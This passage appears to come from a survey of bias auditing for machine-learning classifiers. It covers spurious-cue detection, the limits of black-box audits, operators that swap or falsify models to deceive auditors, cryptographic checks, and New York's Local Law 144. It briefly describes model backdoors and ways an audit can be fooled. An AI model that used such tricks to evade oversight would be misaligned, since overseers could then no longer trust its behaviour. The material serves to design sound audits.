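The test's assumptions are harder to meet in practice. The auditor has to know the learning algorithm and its settings, which Juarez and colleagues suggest finding in patents and technical documentation. The size of the training set matters less. In one experiment the test still had an AUC-ROC of 98% with an eighth of the data, although with a sixteenth it detected only 8% of skewed models. The test's performance also depends heavily on which algorithm the classifier uses. Across seven algorithms trained on income data with a shift between the sexes, the AUC-ROC ranged from 43% for a shallow decision tree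 to 89% for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small trees. The control experiment also requires training many models, which takes little compute for small networks but a great deal for one that takes weeks to train.

The researchers did not measure how often a positive result would be right in practice, because that depends on how common skewed training sets are. Suppose 10 of 100 commercial models were trained on data with the imbalance in the 10% income row. The test would flag 8 of those 10 and about 9 of the other 90, so more than half of the flagged models would be false positives.

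*Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS* (Xu, Xu and Chen, 2023) describes a test for customers who buy a model without seeing its training data. The test checks whether the data covered particular sources, such as reviews of a given film. An inspector collects other reviews of that film, runs them through the model as a set, and uses a classifier trained on comparison models to predict whether the training data included reviews of it. In an experiment with a small version of BERT, these predictions were up to 87% accurate.

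The inspector then uses the films that seem to be included to estimate how varied the training data were and how the share of positive labels differed between two groups. A large difference in labels could come from biased labelling or from a real difference between the groups. The test requires the outputs of every layer of the model, so queries alone are not enough. It also assumes that the inspector can sample sources at random.

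### Finding the cue in the activations

If a classifier relies on a spurious cue, its activations have to encode that cue in some form. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use this to search for spurious correlations in image classifiers. Their method needs white-box access and an audit set with true classes, but the auditor doesn't have to label any groups or suspect a particular cue. For each class, it works as follows:

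1. Collect the images that the model assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record the activations that each patch produces just before the final decision.
2. Split these activations into a small number of concepts, ten for the bird and celebrity photographs in the experiments. A concept is a pattern of activations that recurs across patches, such as the pattern for open water. The method finds concepts W and amounts U, none of them negative, that minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖², where A contains the patches' activations.
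3. For each image of the class that the model missed, and each image that it wrongly assigned to the class, move the activations a one step in the direction that most reduces the error: a′ = a − d∇L(a). Here L is the loss and d is the size of the step. The model's weights stay the same.
4. Check which concepts are present before and after the step. Give each concept a high score if the step usually adds it to missed images and removes it from wrongly included ones.

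A waterbird photographed on land still has a waterbird's beak and feet. If the model misses it, the model's activations probably already represent the beak and feet, and the step adds a representation of water. Similarly, a landbird that the model mistakes for a waterbird probably has water behind it, and the step removes the representation of that water.

Suppose the model misses 100 waterbirds, and the water concept is present in 10 of them before the step and 80 after it. The model also mistakes 50 landbirds for waterbirds, and water is present in 45 of those before the step and 10 after. Each change is 70% of its group, so the concept's score, which is the average of the two, is 0.70. A beak concept scores only 0.10 if it is present in 85 of the missed waterbirds before the step and 95 after, and in 8 of the misclassified landbirds before and 3 after. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts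 that score above 0.55.

On Waterbirds, the concepts above that cut-off mainly represented background. An automatic labelling program gave their most typical patches labels such as "bamboo", "wave" and "sea". To test whether the flagged concepts affected decisions, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each image's activations, rescaled the remainder to its original size, and passed the result through the model's last layer as usual. They also removed the same number of random concepts.

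| Model | Waterbirds, overall accuracy | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 points on CelebA, without retraining. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and the failing group's results improved. The evidence is weaker for CelebA, where worst-group accuracy after removing random concepts has a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points, so removing the flagged concepts may not have helped more than removing random ones.

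The method repairs the model much less effectively than retraining does. Earlier methods that use group labels and retrain all or part of the model reach 87% to 93% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although with a larger network, and 81% to 89% on CelebA.

In CelebA, where sex is the annotated spurious attribute, the flagged concepts correlated only weakly with it, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. In Waterbirds, where the spurious attribute is background, the averages were 0.39 and 0.15. The flagged CelebA concepts seemed to capture the length and shape of hair, eye make-up, lips and sometimes the colour of the background. Vitry and colleagues suggest that sex shows in many parts of a face, which a method based on small patches can't combine into one concept. An auditor with these results could report that the classifier probably relies on features such as hair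 length, but not that it has a single internal representation of sex.

A person still has to judge whether a flagged concept is spurious. One concept flagged for "not blond" consisted entirely of dark hair, which the classifier should respond to. The method can also flag concepts in a model that has no spurious correlation. In models trained on coloured digits with no link between colour and digit, it flagged an average of 1.4 to 2.1 concepts. Removing them lowered average worst-group accuracy from 88% to between 76% and 82%.

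Even when the method finds the right cue, removing it can worsen the failure. In models that did rely on the digits' colour, removing the flagged concepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 31% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the audit set. Colour and shape were probably so entangled in the activations that removing colour also damaged the information about shape.

### Reading cues from the final weights

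Vitry and colleagues' method learns from errors, so it works poorly if the audit set contains few of them. If every waterbird in the audit set is on water, for example, the audit might never expose the model's reliance on water. BEE, introduced in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by looking for spurious cues in a classifier's final weights.

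BEE is designed for classifiers that consist of a single layer on top of a model such as CLIP. The layer has one list of weights for each class. It multiplies these by the numbers in an image's embedding and adds up the results to get the class's score. Because a phrase such as "firefighter" has the same kind of embedding, an auditor can multiply it by the same weights to see how strongly the phrase counts towards each class. For class k and phrase c, BEE's score is

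wₖ · e(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · e(c),

where e(c) is the phrase's embedding, wₖ is the list of weights for class k, and the second term is the lowest result for any class. Subtracting it gives low scores to phrases that count about equally towards every class.

Păduraru and colleagues get their phrases by captioning the training images and extracting keywords. They then use a language model and a dictionary of word relationships to remove phrases that describe the classes themselves. For the class "fire truck", this would remove "fire engine", which is a legitimate reason for the prediction, but keep "firefighter", which is not. BEE ranks the remaining phrases for each class and keeps those above the point where the scores level off.

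Păduraru and colleagues had the training data and trained the final layers themselves. An outside auditor with the weights could apply the same formula to a list of phrases from another source, but the list might leave out the phrase that matters. The method also needs a text encoder that matches the classifier's embeddings, so it would not work directly on an X-ray network that was never connected to text. The researchers used it with CLIP, BLIP2 and SigLIP2 for images and mGTE for text.

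For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 kinds of objects and animals, BEE linked firefighters to the class "fire truck". To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firefighters. None contained a fire truck. The classifier labelled every picture in the first set correctly but only 5.3% of those in the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". The presence of extra people alone is unlikely to explain this, since most of the errors were the specific one that BEE had predicted.

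The size of the effect depends on the pictures, however. In a smaller test with a different image generator, the classifier still recognised half of the peafowl standing with firefighters. Păduraru and colleagues also tested other ImageNet models on the original pictures. An older version of ResNet-50 recognised 30% of the peafowl with firefighters, a newer version recognised 80%, and several of the largest models recognised over 99%. The link between firefighters and fire trucks seems to come from ImageNet, but some models trained on it learn the link more strongly than others.

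BEE can also find cues in text. In a classifier of notes on chest X-rays, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the class "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note reduced the classifier's recall on notes with a finding by 2.2%, even though the phrase doesn't indicate whether the patient is ill.

Finding a cue that affects a class isn't enough to explain a gap between groups. If BEE linked "chest tube" to disease in the hospital tool, the auditor would still have to check whether ill patients in group B are less likely to have tubes than those in group A. Comparing patients with and without tubes within each group would then show how much of the gap the tubes could explain.

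### Changing the background and keeping the bird

Once an auditor suspects that a classifier relies on a cue, the most direct test is to change that cue and nothing else. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (November 2026), Mansouri used such a test to look for weaknesses in groups that an ordinary audit would clear.

Mansouri first tried to predict which of these groups relied most on the background. For each image, the method takes the strength of the classifier's preference for one kind of bird, z, and the output of a probe fitted to recognise the type of background, b. It then calculates how much of z is left after subtracting the best multiple of b:

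surviving fraction = minₐ E[(z − ab)²] / E[z²].

A surviving fraction near zero means that the classifier's preference carries almost no information beyond the background. The rule considers only groups with at least average accuracy and no more than the median loss, and selects the one with the lowest surviving fraction. Two of the four groups in Waterbirds qualified. The fraction was 24.8% for waterbirds on water and 59.0% for landbirds on land, so the rule selected waterbirds on water.

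Mansouri then cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Across five training runs, the classifier was right for 92.0% of the original photographs of waterbirds on water. It was right for 93.2% when the birds were pasted onto a different water background and 40.6% when they were pasted onto land. Pasting alone therefore didn't lower accuracy. The birds were the same, so harder birds can't explain the 52.6-point drop either. An auditor who checked only accuracy on the original photographs would have missed this failure.

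The surviving fraction added very little to this finding, because choosing the group with the lower accuracy or the higher loss would have selected the same group in all five runs. The fraction also depends on whether each group's averages are subtracted first. Without this step, z and b look closely related in the selected group even if they don't vary together within it, because almost every image there shows both a waterbird and water. When Mansouri subtracted the averages, the rule selected the landbirds in every run, and their accuracy dropped by only 26.7 points after the swap.

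Measurements based on z and b slightly improved predictions of which individual birds the classifier would get wrong after the swap. When Mansouri added them to a model that predicted these errors from the classifier's confidence, the AUC rose by 0.015.

In a separate experiment, Mansouri searched for groups with a low value on a related measure, using the difference between CLIP's text embeddings for water and land. The search found a group on which the classifier was 98.8% accurate, but a search with a random direction found equally low values. Nobody has tested whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the background on that group. Training a classifier to score better on the surviving information didn't make it less dependent on the background. Swapping the background still lowered its accuracy by 52.9 points, compared with 52.6 for ordinary training. The useful evidence came from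 the swap, which an auditor can do with black-box access.

### When a model can decline to answer

Some classifiers pass uncertain cases to a person instead of deciding them. If the classifier's confidence depends on a spurious cue, it will pass on more cases from the group that lacks the cue, even when it would have classified them correctly. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied this in *The Margin Knows the Background*, using three vision-language models: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and SigLIP. They used only the models' output scores and did not train or change the models.

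The researchers compared two measures of confidence. The maximum logit is the score of the top class, and the margin is that score minus the runner-up's. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a waterbird to change the background from water to land, and the waterbird score falls from 28 to 26 while the landbird score rises from 22 to 24. The maximum logit falls by 2, and the margin falls by 4, from 6 to 2. The average of the two scores stays at 25.

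Sahoo and colleagues set a cut-off for each measure so that the models would answer about 80% of images. They then calculated the coverage gap, which is the share of all images that a model answered minus the share in the group it answered least often:

| Model | Coverage gap on Waterbirds with margin | With maximum logit | Change in error rate among answered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | +2.3 points |
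| LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | +1.9 points |
| SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | +1.5 points |

The maximum logit spread the answers more evenly across groups, but the models then made more errors on the images they answered. To test whether the more even coverage justified the extra errors, the researchers compared the maximum logit with a margin that had random numbers mixed in. Randomness also evens out coverage, because it affects every group equally, but it makes the margin worse at picking out errors. On Waterbirds, the maximum logit did better than the randomized margin.

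An auditor can calculate a group's coverage from scores and group labels, without true outcomes. Sahoo and colleagues show that a group's average shortfall in coverage across all possible cut-offs is (1 − π)(1/2 − A), where π is the group's share of the cases and A is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. For example, a group with 10% of the cases and an A of 0.3 has an average shortfall of 18 percentage points.

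The margin also contained information about the background that accuracy would have missed. A bird on its usual background had a higher margin than a bird on the opposite one 69% to 75% of the time. Among correctly classified birds, the figure was still 67% to 72%. To check that the background was responsible, the researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds, as Mansouri did. Changing the type of background moved the margin 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. For the average of the two scores, the ratio was only 1.04 to 1.09.

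The pattern did not hold on NICO++, which has images of 60 kinds of objects in six settings. The maximum logit reduced the coverage gap for only two of the three models and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three. For OpenAI's CLIP, adding random numbers to the margin worked better. The groups in both datasets are backgrounds and settings, so the results don't show which measure would be fairer to people. An auditor would have to measure coverage for the groups of people the system serves.

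## What black-box audits cannot establish

Some limits of black-box audits would remain even if every operator answered every query honestly. Others exist because operators have a stake in the result and usually control the interface auditors must use.

### Limits that remain with an honest operator

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 random cases and the classifier gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The audit is therefore good evidence against failure rates above 0.3% but not against lower ones, and a classifier that handles a million cases a year could still fail on 3,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 queries with no failures. The limit is much looser for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the sample contains about 20 of its members, and getting all 20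 right is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% for that group.

These limits apply to averages over the population the auditor samples, not to any particular untested case. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can give guarantees about a black-box system without further assumptions. They add that black-box tests have been unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a certain signal. If 1 input in 100,000 contains the signal, 1,000 random queries have only a 1% chance of including it.

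The auditor may also be unable to control, or even see, everything the classifier uses. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) gives the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which uses thousands of input features. Auditors often study such systems with sock puppets (accounts that imitate users), which use only a fraction of those features. Similarly, suppose a lender's classifier considers how long each applicant has been a customer and rejects long-standing customers from group B more often than those from group A. If all the auditor's test applications come from new accounts, they will not reveal this gap, however many the auditor sends.

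Some auditors try to learn more from the outputs with explanation tools, which estimate how a model's predictions depend on each input. A popular one is the partial dependence plot. For each value v of one input, such as years of experience, the auditor gives everyone in a dataset that value, leaves each person's other inputs rᵢ unchanged, and averages the model's predictions:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ).

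*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) explains how these plots can miss discrimination. A plot can show the effects of only the model's inputs. Suppose a hiring model doesn't take sex as an input and invites everyone with at least ten years' experience to an interview. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have that much experience, their selection rates differ by 30 percentage points. The plot for experience would show only a step at ten years, and the auditor couldn't draw one for sex.

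Averaging can also hide an effect. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers whose chance of an interview rose with age for one sex and fell with age for the other. If the two effects are equally strong and the sexes are equally numerous, the plot for age is flat. Separate plots for men and women would reveal the difference, but an auditor would have to think of making them. Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples cast doubt on every explanation tool that relies only on inputs and outputs, although they demonstrated the problem for only one family of plots. An auditor with group labels could still measure the hiring model's 30-point gap directly.

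### When the operator updates the model

An audit describes the model that answered the queries, and the operator may replace that model during the audit or soon afterwards. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

Operators often have good reasons for an update, such as new data or a change in the market. Yan and Zhang's method protects an audit's result only if the new model gives the same answers to all the audit's queries. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this rules out most useful updates, because those answers often determine nearly the whole model. In their alternative, the operator tells the auditor which family of models it plans to switch to, for example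 from a simple formula to a neural network. The auditor estimates the current model's gap in selection rates from its decisions on random cases, then searches the new family for the "prospect class", which is the set

{f in the new family : |gap(f) − gap(current model)| ≤ ε}.

The operator can switch to any model in this set without making the audit's result wrong by more than ε. A strong audit has to find every such model, while one is enough for a weak audit.

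The number of cases an audit needs depends on how many different ways of treating the two groups the new family allows. Ajarra and Basu measure this with the SP dimension, named after statistical parity. For example, straight-line rules can divide three suitably placed people into approved and rejected in eight ways, but only five of these differ in their effect on the gap between groups. For a weak audit, the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to 1/ε². If the dimension is infinite, a weak audit is impossible. Ajarra and Basu note that practical models avoid this problem because they have a limited number of parameters, but an audit could still require too many cases to be practical if the dimension is very large.

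The researchers tested the method on COMPAS data and student records, replacing a simple formula with either a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. To keep the search manageable, they drew a limited number of candidate models from each family. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on the student records. Both errors exceed the 0.5-point tolerance they had set for the new models.

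The method preserves the gap whatever its size, so a lender with a 20-point gap could pass the audit by switching to another model with a 20-point gap. The method also depends on the operator declaring the new family truthfully and staying within it.

### What an audit can guarantee about a later model

An operator might also choose its next model to suit itself, knowing which cases the auditor has already checked. Manipulation-proof estimation, which Yan and Zhang introduced, is meant to give a guarantee even then. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, define it by two conditions. If h is the model during the audit, S is the audit set, X is the whole population and μ is the gap in selection rates, then

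- |μ(h, S) − μ(h, X)| < ε
- |μ(h′, X) − μ(h″, X)| < ε for any two models h′ and h″ that agree with h on every case in S.

The first condition requires the measured gap to be close to the true one. The second requires all the models in the version space to have nearly the same gap. An operator then can't change the gap by more than ε without changing an answer that the auditor could check again.

Godinot and colleagues proved that if the operator's model could fit any labelling of the population, no strategy for choosing queries satisfies the second condition better than random sampling. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2, and the range that remains after an audit is

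2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited).

Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 members, and an auditor checks 500 people from each group and finds that the model approves 200 of them. If the model can fit any labelling, its answers for the audited people put no constraint on how it treats the other 4,500 in each group. If it approved all the others in A and rejected all the others in B, the approval rates would be 94% and 4%, a gap of 90 percentage points. The reverse would give a gap of −90 points, so the possible gaps span 180 points. For groups of a given size, this span depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each, so choosing them carefully can't narrow it more than choosing them at random.

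Few models can fit every possible labelling of a whole population. Godinot and colleagues argue that the result also applies to models that can fit any answers on a limited audit set while staying accurate elsewhere, as many large models can. But for these models they give only a lower limit on the remaining range, which doesn't strictly rule out a better strategy.

Their experiments suggest that how much the gap can change after an audit depends heavily on the type of model. They audited a random 10% of the people in three datasets, using four kinds of model. On the two larger datasets, the gap could change very little with simple linear models. On the Adult data, it could vary over a range of almost 2 with some tree-based models, so the audit guaranteed practically nothing about a later model.

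The theorem is compatible with the large savings from active auditing, such as BAFA's 144 queries where stratified sampling needed 5,956. BAFA estimates the gap of the model currently answering queries, assuming that the answers are honest and a small surrogate can learn to predict them. If similar comments get similar scores, each answer provides information about many others. A model that can fit any labelling might treat two nearly identical comments differently, in which case an answer about one provides no information about the other. Random sampling would still measure the current gap accurately, because its margin of error doesn't depend on the kind of model. The theorem rules out using a clever choice of queries to guarantee more about what the operator deploys next.

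### How large a later gap could be

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much a gap could grow after an audit of limited size. They count the people whose decisions would widen the gap if the operator reversed them, and call this number N. It consists of the rejected members of the group with the higher selection rate and the approved members of the other group. If the auditor checks B people and the larger group has s_max members, the operator can always find a model that repeats every audited answer and increases the gap by at least

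(N − B)/s_max.

Suppose a classifier approves 40% of each of two groups, A and B, with 5,000 people in each. Reversing its decisions for the 3,000 rejected people in A and the 2,000 approved people in B would approve everyone in A and no one in B. If the auditor checks 1,000 people and only their decisions have to stay the same, the approval gap could later be at least (5,000 − 1,000)/5,000 = 0.8. To guarantee a later gap below 0.05, the auditor would have to check more than 4,750 people, nearly half the population.

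The bound is a worst case because it assumes that the operator wants the largest possible gap, has unlimited computing power, and can deploy any rule that gives the same answers to the audit's queries, however inaccurate. A lender that used such a rule would approve many people who won't repay and reject many who would.

In other ways, the bound favors the auditor, because it assumes that all 1,000 checks go to people whose decisions could widen the gap. Such an audit set would contain only rejected people from A and approved people from B, so it would show a gap of 100 points where none exists. Verma and colleagues also considered auditors who check equal numbers from both groups and must measure the current gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and 1,000 checks, the later gap could still be as large as about 0.9.

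The formula also counts only changes that favour one particular group. In the example neither group is ahead to begin with, so the operator could just as easily favour the other one, and the auditor would have to divide the checks between the two possibilities. The last column of the table shows the result:

| People checked, out of 10,000 | Possible later gap in favour of A | Possible later gap in favour of either group |
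|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4,750 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9,500 | 0 | 0.05 |

The 0.90 in the first row matches the value that Godinot and colleagues' theorem gives for a random sample of 500 people from each group. If the operator could favour either group, guaranteeing a value below 0.05 would require checking more than 95% of the population.

Real models are less flexible than the bound assumes. When Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression model or neural network that agreed with the audited answers, the gap always grew by less than the bound. Checking the cases closest to the classifier's cut-off also left less room for change than checking random cases, especially with neural networks.

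A single audit can't certify what an operator will deploy later, but a repeat audit could easily catch a large change. If the operator answered honestly, a few dozen new random cases would be enough to reveal a gap of 0.8. To know when to repeat the audit, the auditor could use a fingerprint, a set of queries whose answers help show whether two models are the same. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, introduces a simple fingerprint for detecting model changes efficiently and finds that most published methods do no better.

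### Checking that the answers are genuine

An operator may give auditors different answers than it gives users. An auditor who sees only the answers to their own queries has nothing to compare them with. The main defences therefore give the auditor a second source of information or make false answers easier to catch.

An auditor can collect cases whose correct answers are already known. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes testing whether the gap between groups is acceptable and whether the model's answers contradict the known labels more often than an honest model's would. The labels have to stay secret because, as the researchers proved, an operator who knew what the auditor expected could always find answers that pass both tests. The method also fails if the labels show no gap between the groups, since answers with no gap then look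 plausible.

A model's honest answers can still be wrong. In the researchers' experiments, such answers differed from the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, and an auditor who tolerates that much disagreement may overlook some falsified answers. The researchers measured how large a gap could stay hidden in audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. For a model that recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities, the hidden gap shrank to zero as the audit grew, because the task is easier and the auditor could set a stricter limit on disagreement. In the other three settings, which included predicting employment from census data, some of the gap stayed hidden even in the largest audits.

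The auditor can also compare the answers from the official audit interface with those that users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues report in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant differences between the data from TikTok's official interface and what its public site showed. Such differences aren't necessarily deliberate.

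An audit interface rarely matches the public application exactly. A hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for sex, for example, while the public form takes only a CV, so the auditor has to guess the applicant's sex from the first name. In the paper's example, with French names, the guess is right 94.2% of the time. An honest operator would therefore produce about 7 mismatches on average in 127 comparisons, and 13 or more would be suspicious because fewer than 5% of honest audits would produce that many by chance. In a simulation on the Adult data, using 127 of the 750 available queries for comparisons gave a 70% chance of detecting an interface whose answers differed just enough from the real ones to pass the audit. With about 340 comparisons, detection was practically certain.

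The auditor has to get the 94.2% figure from an independent source, such as a census. An operator who supplied it could understate the accuracy of the guesses, and the auditor would then attribute real discrepancies to wrong guesses. The comparison also assumes that the operator doesn't recognise the auditor on the public site.

Cryptography can help in two ways. The first is to hide which answers matter, which is what Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues do in their 2026 protocol. The operator labels a large set of candidate cases, and the auditor uses only a secret part of it. A technique called private information retrieval lets the auditor fetch those answers without the operator learning which ones they are. To disguise a gap, the operator would have to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes it easier to catch. If the auditor includes k control cases with known answers, and the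 operator can't recognise them and falsifies a share m of all answers, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

With 50 control cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 22% if 0.5% of the answers are false and 92% if 5% are. The protocol needs a regulator with the power to impose it, but the operator doesn't have to modify its model.

The second way is to have the operator prove a claim about its real decisions with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the operator commits to a model. The verifier then receives a hash, a short code that fixes a record without revealing it, for every query the model answers. At the audit, the operator proves that the records match these hashes and that the gap in selection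 rates is below a set threshold. The check covers queries from actual use, not only an audit set, but it doesn't cover error rates. Godinot and colleagues add that such methods typically need the operator's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that the data behind it are genuine. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* makes this point about audits in which several parties combine their results. Each party can prove that it did its calculation correctly, but not that it used the model's real answers, and an auditor might also be secretly working with the operator. The paper's system therefore compares each auditor's new report with that auditor's own earlier ones, to avoid penalising honest auditors whose results are merely unusual.

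### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that the weaknesses of black-box testing are a reason to give auditors more access. With queries alone, an auditor can show that a failure exists by finding an example, but has little evidence that no failure exists. White-box access could provide more evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit users' politics. Finding nothing in the model's activations that distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it doesn't than finding no examples in many test conversations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for studying activations are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

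Companies worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a remote interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in secure rooms on site. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also handle confidential data under contracts and professional rules.

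Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She rejects the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs to test, because her own audits use all the historical data she can get and examine how the system treated real people. She agrees that black-box audits don't show which component failed or how to fix it, but says diagnosis and repair aren't an auditor's job. She thinks auditors should decide whether something is going wrong, and that paying them to fix it as well would give them a reason to find problems they can fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care about its reasoning.

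For measuring gaps between known groups, the evidence favours O'Neil. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's experiments, extra queries improved the estimates more than access to a model's internal layers did. Her position is weaker on rare failures, which may not appear in any historical record. Her audits also often need more than query access, because they use records that companies supply, sometimes only after a regulator insists. Many outside researchers and journalists can't get such data. A system can pass "consistently" only if somebody keeps testing it, and O'Neil agreed in a reply to a reader that systems need constant monitoring because things change in unexpected ways.

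Le Merrer and Tredan point out that auditors usually have no choice but to treat a system as a black box, and that many supposedly black-box methods already assume some inside knowledge, such as the full list of inputs. More knowledge makes an audit more efficient, but it also ties the method to one system, which the operator may soon replace. It also gives the operator new ways to deceive the auditor, who has to trust whatever the operator discloses. They therefore recommend assumptions that are "as dark as possible", meaning that auditors should rely on as little inside knowledge as they can. Auditors should also be able to verify that knowledge independently, for example by using legal powers to inspect the operator's servers.

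Le Merrer and Tredan don't specify which facts operators should have to disclose. The results on later models suggest that disclosing the type of model helps an auditor only if the type is restrictive. If an operator declares a linear formula with ten inputs, an audit of moderate size can put a tight bound on the gap of any later formula of the same kind. If it declares only a large neural network, the auditor learns almost nothing about the next version, and would benefit more from a commitment to report every update and allow a new audit.

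## Bias audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Auditors under this law usually get records of a tool's real decisions, which outside researchers rarely get, but the law requires very little calculation from those records.

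### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to assess applicants or employees up for promotion, mainly for jobs tied to an office in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit. Neither does one that uses a tool only to find people and invite them to apply, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

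The employer, not the vendor, has to make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each category's selection rate and then its impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

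The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample, regardless of the employer's cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. If the employer interviews the top 200, of whom 150 are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the impact ratio will still be 1.00.

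The data must normally come from the tool's use on real candidates. Several employers may pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set requirements for test data. Auditors may not infer anyone's sex or race, which rules out methods such as BISG. They must leave out people whose category is unknown and report how many there were.

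Auditors may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they still have to publish its size and selection rate. In the rule's own example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Leaving out such a small group avoids a nearly meaningless ratio, but the smallest groups then get the least scrutiny.

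The law doesn't require audits to report error rates. An impact ratio of 1.00 means statistical parity, which can hold while error rates differ widely. Error rates would be hard to require because employers' records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. The law also doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool because of an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

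### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits usually compare the impact ratios with 0.8. This threshold comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50% of men, it meets the threshold by selecting at least 40% of women.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but the employer can defend the practice by showing it serves a business need. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

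The rule is also lenient when selection rates are high. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 79% of another, the impact ratio is 0.81, even though the tool rejects the second group more than ten times as often.

The federal government is now trying to abandon the guidelines behind the rule. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that the guidelines allow liability based on unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. A proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule had yet been issued, National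 Law Review reported. The Supreme Court will also hear a case on liability for unequal effects that could influence employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio itself, so auditors in New York would still have to calculate it if the guidelines were withdrawn. The law's categories are more vulnerable to federal changes because the city's rule takes them from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that form. If it does, the city might have to write its own list of categories.

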